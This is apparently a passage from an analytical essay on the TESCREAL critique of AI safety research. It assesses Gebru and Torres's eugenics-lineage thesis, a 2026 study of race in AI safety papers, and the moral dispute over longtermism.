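By 2023 TESCREAL had become part of a wider quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists it among the charges that ethics researchers make, and notes that some trace all alignment concerns to eugenics. Most of the evidence Gebru and Torres offer does not support a claim that strong. Torres has since restated the main thesis in a reference entry, *TESCREAL*, which adds nineteenth-century Russian cosmism to the bundle's roots and says that the AGI race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

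*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, uses a looser framework than TESCREAL. It treats transhumanism as one expression of a broader belief that technology is the best way to solve any problem. It finds that people use longtermism both to warn about existential risks and to argue that humanity's future requires AGI. This account fits the evidence better than one that describes a single ideology with a single effect.

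*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the most ambitious recent paper, takes the eugenic lineage as a starting point and tests other claims. It uses language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sets out three expectations with the results that would count against each. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race and none made it central. Silva and Oduro call this neglect "not an accident" but a feature of the field's intellectual roots.

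Their figures show that safety papers rarely discuss race, but not that eugenics is the reason. They assigned each paper to one category and defined ethics research as work on harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. Race-focused papers are also rare at the machine learning and language conferences, where about 114 of the 254 appeared, or 0.17% of everything published there. At that rate, 2,182 papers on any subject would include only three or four. A better test of the lineage would be whether safety researchers who came through the founding network pay less attention to racial harm than those who did not.

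### The moral criticism

Much of Gebru and Torres's criticism of AI companies does not depend on transhumanism's links to eugenics. For example, a system that is supposed to do everything is harder to test than one that reads X-rays. Anyone can check this, along with energy use, workers' pay and whether a company documents its training data, without knowing the builders' philosophy. Gebru and Torres's complaint that companies use distant dangers to distract from present harms is also about conduct. Supporting it would require evidence that the warnings reduced scrutiny, since telling lawmakers that a product might kill everyone could equally increase scrutiny.

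The criticism of longtermism is moral and needs a moral answer. Torres fears that people who expect trillions of future lives will accept almost any harm to those alive now, and quotes Bostrom's description of past catastrophes as "mere ripples" on the great sea of life. Brennan replies that climate policy also asks people to make sacrifices for those not yet born, and that large funders support both present and future causes. This is a reasonable defence of what most longtermists do, but it doesn't fully answer Torres's objection to the theory. Brennan admits that longtermists struggle to name the principle on which they reject its more extreme conclusions.

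Tracing where an ideology came from cannot settle either dispute, and the same method can be used equally well against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces the critics' language about millenarian movements to Christian theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if this history is correct, Gebru and Torres could still be right about AI companies.

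The policies people support don't follow neatly from their intellectual ancestry either. Torres thinks Yudkowsky's ideology endangers the world but, as Brennan points out, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.
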